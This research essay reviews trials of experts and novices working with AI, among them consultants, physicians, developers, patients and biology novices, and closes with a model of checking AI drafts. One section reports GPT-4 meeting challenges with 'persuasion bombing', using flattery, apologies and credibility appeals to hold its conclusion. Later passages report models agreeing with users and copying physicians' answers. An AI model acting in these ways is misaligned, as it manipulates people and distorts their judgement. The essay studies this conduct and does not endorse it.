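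When consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendation, it tended to respond with more arguments for it, at first adding statistics and supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges produced a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

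Stackpole (2026), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model. If so, most of the consultants did not challenge it.

Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. A model that defends a reasonable recommendation is doing what a good analyst would do. Walsh's account also doesn't cover how often the consultants changed their minds, or how they would have performed if the model had backed down.

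Other research has found nearly the opposite, with models giving in too easily to whatever the user believes. One possible explanation is that a model tends to stay consistent with whichever came first in the conversation, its own recommendation or the user's opinion. In either case, asking the model whether it is sure provides little independent evidence. The expert would learn more by looking up one of the statistics or giving the problem to a different model in a fresh conversation.

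### Physicians who barely used a better diagnosis

Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because nobody sees the harm when an expert ignores good advice. The most widely discussed example comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

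Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt written by the researchers, scored 92%. Seniority made little difference. The estimated benefit was 0.5 points for fully qualified attending physicians and 3 points for residents, who are still in training, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

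Physicians in the trial may have failed to get good advice from GPT-4 as often as they rejected it. A physician who asked one narrow question, such as the causes of a particular rash, never saw the answer that scored 92%, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians saw the right answer and rejected it. The researchers had also refined their prompt, and a model that writes thorough lists may score well when graders give points for each piece of evidence.

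Two later trials changed how physicians used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a new workflow with 70 US physicians, using the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The physicians pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Some physicians saw the model's assessment before writing their own, and others after.

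*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan. Physicians took 20 hours of training, and researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without GPT-4o. Of the 60 who enrolled, 58 finished.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
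| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | 83% | 71% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the physicians' score without AI and the score of the AI alone was closed when physicians used AI. The figures for Goh and colleagues are medians and the others are averages. (Everett and colleagues also give the AI's score as 90%, which appears to be a rounded median.) In both later trials, the physicians with AI closed most of the gap but did not beat the AI.

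It isn't clear which change made the difference. Everett and colleagues credit the design of the collaboration, since the model alone scored about as well as in the earlier trial. But pasting in the whole case may have been enough, and no group used ordinary ChatGPT that way. The physicians were also more used to AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. In Pakistan, both groups had taken the course, so the trial measures the benefit of GPT-4o after training, not the benefit of the training itself. Physicians there also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve.

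Unmodified ChatGPT can also help trained doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 US physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher on open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. So the small benefit in the study by Goh and colleagues may be partly specific to diagnosis, where a physician may settle on an answer early and have little reason to ask for another.

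The AI outscored the physicians who used it, so on these cases they would have done better on average by copying it. But according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the Pakistani trial, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Those cases involved warning signs and details of context that the model seems to have missed. To gain from copying the AI without doing worse on those cases, physicians would have to recognise them.

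Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored slightly higher overall than those who saw it later, though the difference could easily be chance. They did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results don't rule out uncritical acceptance, because the model was usually right and accepting its answer usually helped. The trial doesn't show which order is safer when the model is wrong.

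Going second affected the model too. It was told to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. Yet all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared on the model's own list in 48% of sampled cases when the prompt already included the physician's answer, compared with 3% when it did not. In the 2025 preprint of the same trial, Everett and colleagues connect this to language models' tendency to agree with users, which may come from training on human ratings that reward agreement.

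### Experts who misjudge the benefit

An expert who can't tell whether the AI is helping may keep using it when it isn't, or give up on it when it is. In a 2025 METR trial, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down, and they also tested whether the developers noticed. The trial followed 16 experienced open-source developers doing real tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers used early-2025 tools, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

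Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) reports that they estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by about 20%. Economics experts had forecast savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. At the measured rate, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, but a developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

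These developers knew their subject extremely well, but they didn't know how long a task would have taken without AI. Waiting for a model may also feel less tiring than writing code, so a slower task can seem quicker.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR's follow-up of February 2026 covered 57 developers, including 10 from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, both include zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done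 without AI.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but it can't say by how much.

People's own estimates are higher. In METR's survey of May 2026, workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 as of March 2025 and by 2 as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, learning about the bias makes people more cautious, though not necessarily more accurate. Alternatively, the staff may do work in which AI helps less.

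A developer can better measure how AI affects their speed by copying METR's method on a small scale. They would list a few dozen similar tasks in advance, toss a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and time them all. The hard part is including the tasks that would be painful to do without AI.

### Habits that helped in experiments

Giving people a reason to be accurate reduced over-reliance in the experiments with film questions. In one of them, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. With this incentive, participants with access to AI consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%, still well below the 27% that paid participants got right without AI. A larger penalty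 might have had more effect, but professionals already face serious consequences for mistakes, and the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice when they knew they were being assessed.

A checklist, which helped more of the NASA scientists find false references, suits errors that an expert could easily find but doesn't expect.

The best-supported way for experts to avoid relying too little on the AI is to give it the whole problem and then compare its answer with their own point by point. Physicians who did this after answering a case themselves improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. Everett and colleagues did not test having physicians write down their answer first and keep it out of the prompt so that the model could not copy it.

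## How well people do outside their own field with AI

People can compare the AI's answer with their own only if they can produce one. A patient with a sudden headache usually can't, and neither can a programmer whose employer wants an article for investors. People outside software succeeded with Claude Code almost as often as software workers did, but many of the outsiders were probably working on problems from their own fields. Other researchers have given people tasks that normally need knowledge they lack. The results range from outsiders matching specialists to outsiders doing worse than people with a search engine.

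Part of that range comes from who people are compared with. It is easier to beat other novices than to match specialists, and easier to match specialists working without AI than those using it. Results also depend on how far the task is from what people already know and how well the AI would do it alone.

### Programmers writing about investing

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied 78 employees of IG, a British trading company, who each planned and then wrote an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, who write such articles regularly. Twenty-six were marketing specialists, who know what the articles are for but don't write them. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's AI tools, and graders scored each plan and article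 from 1 to 5.

The groups differed in "knowledge distance", the researchers' term for how much the knowledge a task needs differs from the knowledge people use in their own occupation. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, compares it to music, where a woodwind player can learn another woodwind instrument more easily than a string instrument.

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
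|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

In planning, AI narrowed the gap between the technologists and the web analysts from 0.80 points to 0.07, and both marketers and technologists with AI scored higher than analysts without it. In writing, only the marketers came close to the analysts. AI seems not to have changed the quality of the technologists' articles. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives their average score as 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, but Rand gives 3.42 as the score with AI. Rand's version fits the roughly 13% shortfall he reports, so the magazine may have swapped the two numbers.

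Participant interviews reported in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggest that the technologists fell behind because they edited the AI's text as if it were technical documentation. They cut what they saw as marketing spin, shortened articles below the length that does well in search engines, and removed lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist did not understand the opening hooks the AI suggested and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

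But Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. If the copied text scored about 3.4, the AI's writing was mediocre by IG's standards, and the analysts and marketers improved it. If the technologists edited the text that scored 3.4, their changes may have made it worse. Grading some unedited AI articles would show which explanation matters more.

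Candelon and Bojinov think planning performance was easier to equalise because an outline follows a template, so even a novice can judge whether a suggestion is reasonable. Planning still takes expertise, since the analysts were well ahead without AI, but the AI could write that expertise down as a list of headings, keywords and points to cover. An article, by contrast, depends on many small choices of tone and emphasis that the writer has to judge in context.

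The twelve web analysts were split between working with and without AI, so each of their averages probably covers about six people. That is too few for the scores of 3.92 and 3.96 to establish that marketers write as well as analysts. AI probably also saved the technologists time, which the grades don't measure. Across all participants, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. If the technologists saved a similar share of their time, they produced articles of the same quality about four times as fast.

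### Consultants doing data science

IG's analysts and outsiders had the same AI, but *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, compared outsiders who had AI with specialists who did not. The outsiders were management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. They attempted jobs for which the firm would normally bring in a data scientist. One of the two meanings of "exoskeleton" comes from this experiment.

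The researchers randomly assigned consultants to 20 minutes of training in either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow (a website where programmers answer one another's questions) and other public resources. Each consultant then attempted two of three tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction, with 90 minutes for each. The data scientists who helped write the tasks made them too hard for GPT-4 to solve alone, so that a person would have to contribute at several steps.

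Consultants with ChatGPT outscored the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Consultants with ChatGPT who had some coding skills did as well as the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. As a group, though, the consultants with ChatGPT scored lower than the data scientists, and the gap was large on the prediction task.

The comparison favors the consultants because the data scientists worked without AI. The gap would probably be wider if the data scientists also had ChatGPT, which is the comparison a firm needs when deciding whom to put on a project. Dropout may bias the results in the other direction. The trial involved 986 consultants, but the paper's headline sample is 573 and only 487 handed in work. If people struggling without ChatGPT were more likely to give up, the control group's scores came from its stronger members,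 and the true gain from ChatGPT is larger than the measured one.

Afterwards the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues call the upskilling "temporary" for this reason. The result isn't surprising, since participants worked for a few hours against a deadline and had much more reason to finish the task than to study it. The two groups scored about the same, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT taught participants less than Stack Overflow did.

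### Apprentices working beyond their training

An experiment in Germany seems to contradict the finding about knowledge. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools. Germany standardises what apprentices learn, so the researchers could tell which tasks lay outside the training. Each apprentice did one task from the curriculum and two outside it that required the skills of a junior software or network engineer. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned apprentices either to get a ChatGPT Pro account or to work without the internet.

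On tasks beyond their training, apprentices with ChatGPT earned 26–31 percentage points more of the available marks than those without it. Across all the tasks, AI roughly doubled their performance. Some of the gain came from apprentices attempting work they would otherwise have left blank, especially on the tasks that those without AI found hardest. Among apprentices who submitted something, those with AI still scored higher.

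Apprentices then answered four questions about each task without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood the material at least as well as those who had not, and better on several tasks. The consultants showed no such benefit, but the two studies used different tests. Brosch and colleagues asked about the task an apprentice had just finished, while Wiles and colleagues asked technical questions on similar topics, which tests whether knowledge carries over to a new problem.

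The apprentices also had years of IT training that could help them understand an explanation, while most of the consultants had never written code. Apprentices given an impossible task without help had little chance to learn from it, so the control group was easy to match. Neither result shows what people would remember a month later.

The German gains are hard to compare with the consultants' gains. Apprentices without AI had no internet access, as in a vocational exam, so the measured gain includes any benefit a search engine would have provided. The gain is also relative to other apprentices, so it doesn't show that apprentices with AI worked as well as software engineers.

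The apprentices resemble IG's marketers more than its programmers in knowledge distance, because even the advanced tasks belonged to their own field. The largest gain, of up to 44 points, came on the task from the curriculum. AI may help most where people know most, but ChatGPT may also have handled that task best. Gains also tended to be larger for apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median. This difference came mainly from questions about using AI effectively rather than understanding how it works.

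### Patients asking about symptoms

Lay people asking about symptoms often use a model that could do better without their input, whereas the model the consultants and apprentices used required their help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a 20-year-old student getting a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

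The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where the right answer got lost.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

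People without a chatbot named a relevant condition in roughly 45% of answers, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. The models alone chose the same action as the doctors 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models did so at most 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without a chatbot.

The drop between the first two rows of the table reflects what people told the model and how it interpreted their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the first message left out some of the information needed, and in nine of those the person never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. The models made mistakes too. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was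 told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also lost information between the models' replies and their own answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added very little. This is the novice's low d′ again, except that participants had to choose among several answers instead of accepting or rejecting one.

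Lack of medical knowledge can't explain the whole loss. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than the human participants did but far less often than the models did when they were given the scenario directly. Some information seems to get lost when a case is presented through conversation, even when the patient is played by a model with considerable medical knowledge.

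Real patients might do worse than the participants, who were given a written description of the case. A patient starts with a sensation and has to work out how to describe it, a stage that such tests skip and that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap". On the other hand, someone in pain has more reason to read the reply carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms.

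### What newer chatbots changed

Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024. The clearest progress since then has been in getting information out of the patient, by having the chatbot lead the conversation instead of the user. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses.

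The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The versions differed in their instructions, so this gain did not require a more capable model. Versions that followed the standard questions taught in medical training included the right diagnosis among their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

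Breda and colleagues counted a diagnosis as right if it matched the one the user reported getting from a clinician. They scored the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses, not the user's conclusion. A person who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide what to do, and participants in the UK experiment were poor at choosing from a list of two.

Other tests of newer systems have scored the advice itself. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance directly to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges urgency. According to the account of their results in *CARE-Bench* (2026), it recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability,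 shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that such failure rates depend partly on the format of the questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models made major safety errors.

An accurate answer can also be hard to use. In a May 2026 example from *CARE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 replied to a user who was dizzy at the time. It needed to ask a specific question, but did so only at the end of a reply full of relevant medical content. A doctor would recognise that question as the important part, but a dizzy patient might not read that far. Improving the model's medical knowledge won't solve this problem unless its replies also make clear what to do next. These tests don't show whether lay people who use newer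 chatbots make better decisions, because they score only the model.

### Novices in biology, on paper and in the laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether language models let novices do advanced biology, some of which could be misused. Both used models from around mid-2025. In one study, novices answered written questions and did computer tasks, and in the other they worked in a laboratory.

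In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written tests over two months, alternating between using several language models and using the internet alone. A separate group of 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer computer tasks under one of these two conditions. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher than novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

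Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Their adjusted accuracy was just over 17%, about three and a half times the control group's 5% or so. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. When novices with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45%.

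The models often scored higher alone than novices did using AI. On the molecular biology test, the AI alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. On the pathogen test, the two were level. The novices clearly beat the models only on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where they scored 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model. A few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, which may explain some of the difference.

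Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, but those who knew little biology may have replaced right answers as well as wrong ones. AI gave no advantage on one long task for which both groups received the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with AI scored 53.4%, a difference too small to show which did better. The paper may already have contained what people needed, leaving less for the AI to add, but some models also refused to help with this task.

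The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), followed 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks. All had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

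The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was a success rate of 68.8% with AI against 55.3% without, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. The trial compared novices only with other novices, so it doesn't show how either group would compare with a trained biologist.

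Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Handling equipment is partly a physical skill, and a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

### What was left for the person to do

Knowledge distance explains the IG results well, but not all the results. The philosophy and English graduates in the biology study were at least as far from virology as IG's programmers were from marketing, yet they beat experts on a written test. The AI's performance on its own doesn't explain the results either. The consultants gained a lot from a model that couldn't solve their tasks, and lay people gained nothing from models that named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. The results make more sense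 in terms of what the person still had to contribute.

| Task | What the person had to contribute | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an article | Recognising a reasonable outline | Outsiders level with specialists |
| Writing an article | Judging tone, length and sales language | Marketers about level, technologists behind |
| Data science | Completing steps that GPT-4 could not do alone | Better than without AI, behind data scientists overall |
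| IT tasks beyond training | Applying related IT knowledge | Much better than without AI |
| Judging symptoms | Describing the case and choosing among suggestions | No better than without AI, and worse at naming conditions |
| Written biology tests | Passing on a complete question and settling on an answer | Above experts on most tests, often below the AI alone |
| Laboratory biology | Doing the work by hand | No clear difference in finishing |

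A novice can pass on a biology question without understanding it because the question is already complete, and the model's reply can serve as the answer. A patient has to write the question and then pick out the important part of the reply, and both take medical knowledge. IG's programmers could pass on the request but had to decide which parts of the text to keep. The distance between a person's own field and the subject therefore matters most when they have to add, select or change something. The marketers and apprentices could do some of this because they knew a related subject.

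This is only a plausible pattern, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. They used different models, and their participants ranged from paid volunteers to employees whose bosses were watching. Researchers could test the pattern by repeating the medical study with the same model, but having the chatbot conduct the interview and end with a single clear instruction, which would remove the two weak points. If knowledge matters mainly at those points, lay people should come much closer to the model's own score.

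The pattern also suggests that an outsider should sometimes give the AI the whole problem and use its answer unchanged. That would have helped many of the lay people and biology novices, but it would not have worked for the consultants, whose tasks were beyond GPT-4. To choose correctly, people need to know which problems the AI can solve, and using it doesn't necessarily teach them this. When Wiles and colleagues asked consultants to predict which questions ChatGPT could answer, those who had just spent hours working with it did worse than those who had not.

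## Who gains more from AI, experts or novices

Whether experts or novices gain more from AI depends on how often the AI is right and what each person can do when it's wrong. A novice who can't tell which problems the AI can solve may still gain a great deal if it solves most of them. An expert can correct some of the AI's wrong answers, but could already do much of the work alone.

### A model of asking, checking and repairing

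A simple model combining these parts shows how the same rules can narrow the gap between experts and novices on one task and widen it on another. All of the model's numbers are invented.

A person asks the AI for a draft, checks it and tries to repair any error they notice. The model has four quantities:

- *a* is the chance that the draft is right, which a better request can raise.
- *h* is the hit rate, the chance that the person notices when a draft is wrong.
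- *r* is the chance that they can repair an error they have noticed.
- *f* is the false alarm rate, the chance that they reject a draft that was right.

The person succeeds if the draft is right and they accept it, which has a probability of *a*(1 − *f*). They also succeed if the draft is wrong but they notice and repair it, which has a probability of (1 − *a*)*hr*. Adding the two gives their overall chance of success, *Q*:

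Q = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)hr

A correct draft that the person rejects counts as lost.

Suppose the expert and the novice both reject 5% of correct drafts. The expert notices 70% of wrong drafts and can repair 80% of those, so the expert fixes 56% of all wrong drafts. The novice notices 20% and can repair 30% of those, so the novice fixes 6%.

| | Chance the draft is right | Success alone | Success with AI | Gain in points |
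|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine task, expert | 80% | 75% | 87% | 12 |
| Routine task, novice | 70% | 20% | 68% | 48 |
| Hard task, expert | 50% | 50% | 76% | 26 |
| Hard task, novice | 20% | 5% | 24% | 19 |

For the expert on the routine task, for example, *Q* is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.87.

AI shrinks the gap between the expert and the novice on the routine task from 55 points to 19, because it gives the novice a correct draft 70% of the time. On the hard task, the gap grows from 45 points to 52, because most of the drafts the novice gets are wrong and the novice can fix few of them.

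On the hard task, using the expert's request would raise the novice's success rate from 24% to about 51%. If the novice started with their own request but checked and repaired the drafts as well as the expert does, the rate would rise to 64%. Checking and repairing matter more here because so many of the novice's drafts need them.

If the novice's drafts on the hard task were right slightly more often, 28% of the time instead of 20%, the gap would be no wider than it was without AI.

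Better models help the novice more. Each 10-point rise in *a* adds about 4 points to the expert's success rate and 9 to the novice's, because the expert would have rescued many of the bad drafts anyway. As *a* approaches 1, both success rates approach 95% and the gap between them disappears. The remaining 5% are correct drafts that they reject, so both would then do better to accept every draft.

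On the hard task, the gap is 45 points without AI and 52 with the AI drafts in the table. If those drafts became as good as the ones for the routine task, the gap would fall to 19 points. AI could therefore widen a gap for a few years and then narrow it.

The model leaves out time, follow-up questions and the option of ignoring the AI. Like the earlier checking example, it also keeps people's skill at catching errors fixed as the AI improves. Giving both people the same false alarm rate probably overstates the novice's results, since readers without medical training in the radiology study rejected far more correct reports than the radiologists did.

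### Evidence that AI narrows the gap

Customer support is close to the model's routine task. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant built on a language model older than ChatGPT. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the novice or less skilled workers improved by roughly 30–34%, while the effect on the most experienced was small. The gap therefore narrowed in both absolute and relative terms.

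Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked with or without the April 2023 version of GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person may fall on opposite sides of it, and people can't easily tell which side a task is on. The researchers built one set of tasks that GPT-4 could handle and another that it could not handle without help, and gave each to about half of the consultants.

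In one experiment, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by answering up to 18 questions that GPT-4 could handle, such as how to divide the market and what to write in a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more questions and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| | Average quality |
|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 |
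| GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting | 5.86 |

Every consultant had done a similar task without AI beforehand, so the researchers could sort them by skill. Those in the bottom half on that task improved by about 43% with AI, compared with 17% for the top half.

These percentages probably exaggerate the narrowing, because they seem to compare each AI user's later score with their own earlier one. Some people in the bottom half just had a bad first task and would have improved anyway. Across all 385 consultants, those who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the later ones on average, so much of the gap between the two halves would probably have closed without AI. Comparing bottom-half consultants who had AI with those who didn't would avoid this problem.

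Law students showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained most.

Cruces and colleagues ran the largest recent test. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, answered an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. They had to diagnose the problem from a report containing text, a figure and a table, then propose a solution. The researchers randomly gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

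They also divided participants by education. The less educated group had finished less than half of a degree or other course after secondary school, or had never started one. The scores below are in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) from the average of less educated people without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
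| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated people, and the small gap that remained could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI easily outscored more educated people without it.

A language model graded the answers, and it might give higher scores to text from another language model. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their scores and the model's was above 0.9. About a third of participants didn't finish the experiment, but the share was similar with and without AI.

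The experiment is better evidence about general ability than about subject expertise, because Cruces and colleagues deliberately designed a task that needed no knowledge of a particular business. They also loaded the report into the assistant in advance, so it had the crucial facts even if a participant left one out of the prompt. In the model's terms, this help, which the patients with headaches did not have, brings the less educated person's *a* close to the more educated person's.

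More educated participants gave the assistant more specific instructions and more often combined its text with their own. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to copy its text in full. They still gained more, presumably because the text they copied was usually good.

### When AI misleads the experts

The other 373 consultants in the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interviews with company insiders, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. GPT-4 would produce the wrong answer from the instructions and the files.

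| | Correct recommendation | Coherence of the written answer, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting | 60.0% | 7.33 |

On average, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often. (The abstract gives this as 19% less likely to be right, but the relative drop is about 23%.) Their answers were more coherent, though, so a manager who judged the reports on coherence would have preferred the group with the most mistakes. Consultants given the guide to prompting did better on the shoe tasks but worse on this one, perhaps because the guide made them more confident in the tool.

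If GPT-4's draft was always wrong, and consultants who noticed the error could then solve the case as often as those without AI, the results imply that about 84% of consultants with only GPT-4 noticed the error, and about 71% of those who also had the guide. Those rates would be quite good, but the consultants would still have done better without the AI.

This loss doesn't by itself show that AI widens the gap between experts and novices, because these consultants were all working in their own field. A misleading AI could even narrow the gap. Suppose the expert in the model succeeds 85% of the time alone and the novice 5%, and only 10% of the AI's drafts are right, regardless of who asks. With the AI, the expert's success rate falls to 60% and the novice's rises to 15%, so the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 45.

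According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Choi and Schwarcz found in another experiment that law students at the bottom of the class improved enormously on exams with AI, while those at the top did worse. A smaller gap between them is bad news if it comes partly from strong students writing weaker answers.

GPT-4 of April 2023 is now a very old model, and a current one might well find the clue in the interviews. The 19-point figure applies only to that model and that case, but the result is still a useful example of what happens on any task that is beyond the AI's ability.

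### Evidence that AI widens the gap

In a field experiment in Kenya, AI assistance widened the gap between stronger and weaker small-business owners. Otis and colleagues gave the owners AI business assistance; their results date from 2024 and so come from older models. Cruces and colleagues report that the assistance had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment gained, while those who had been doing badly lost.

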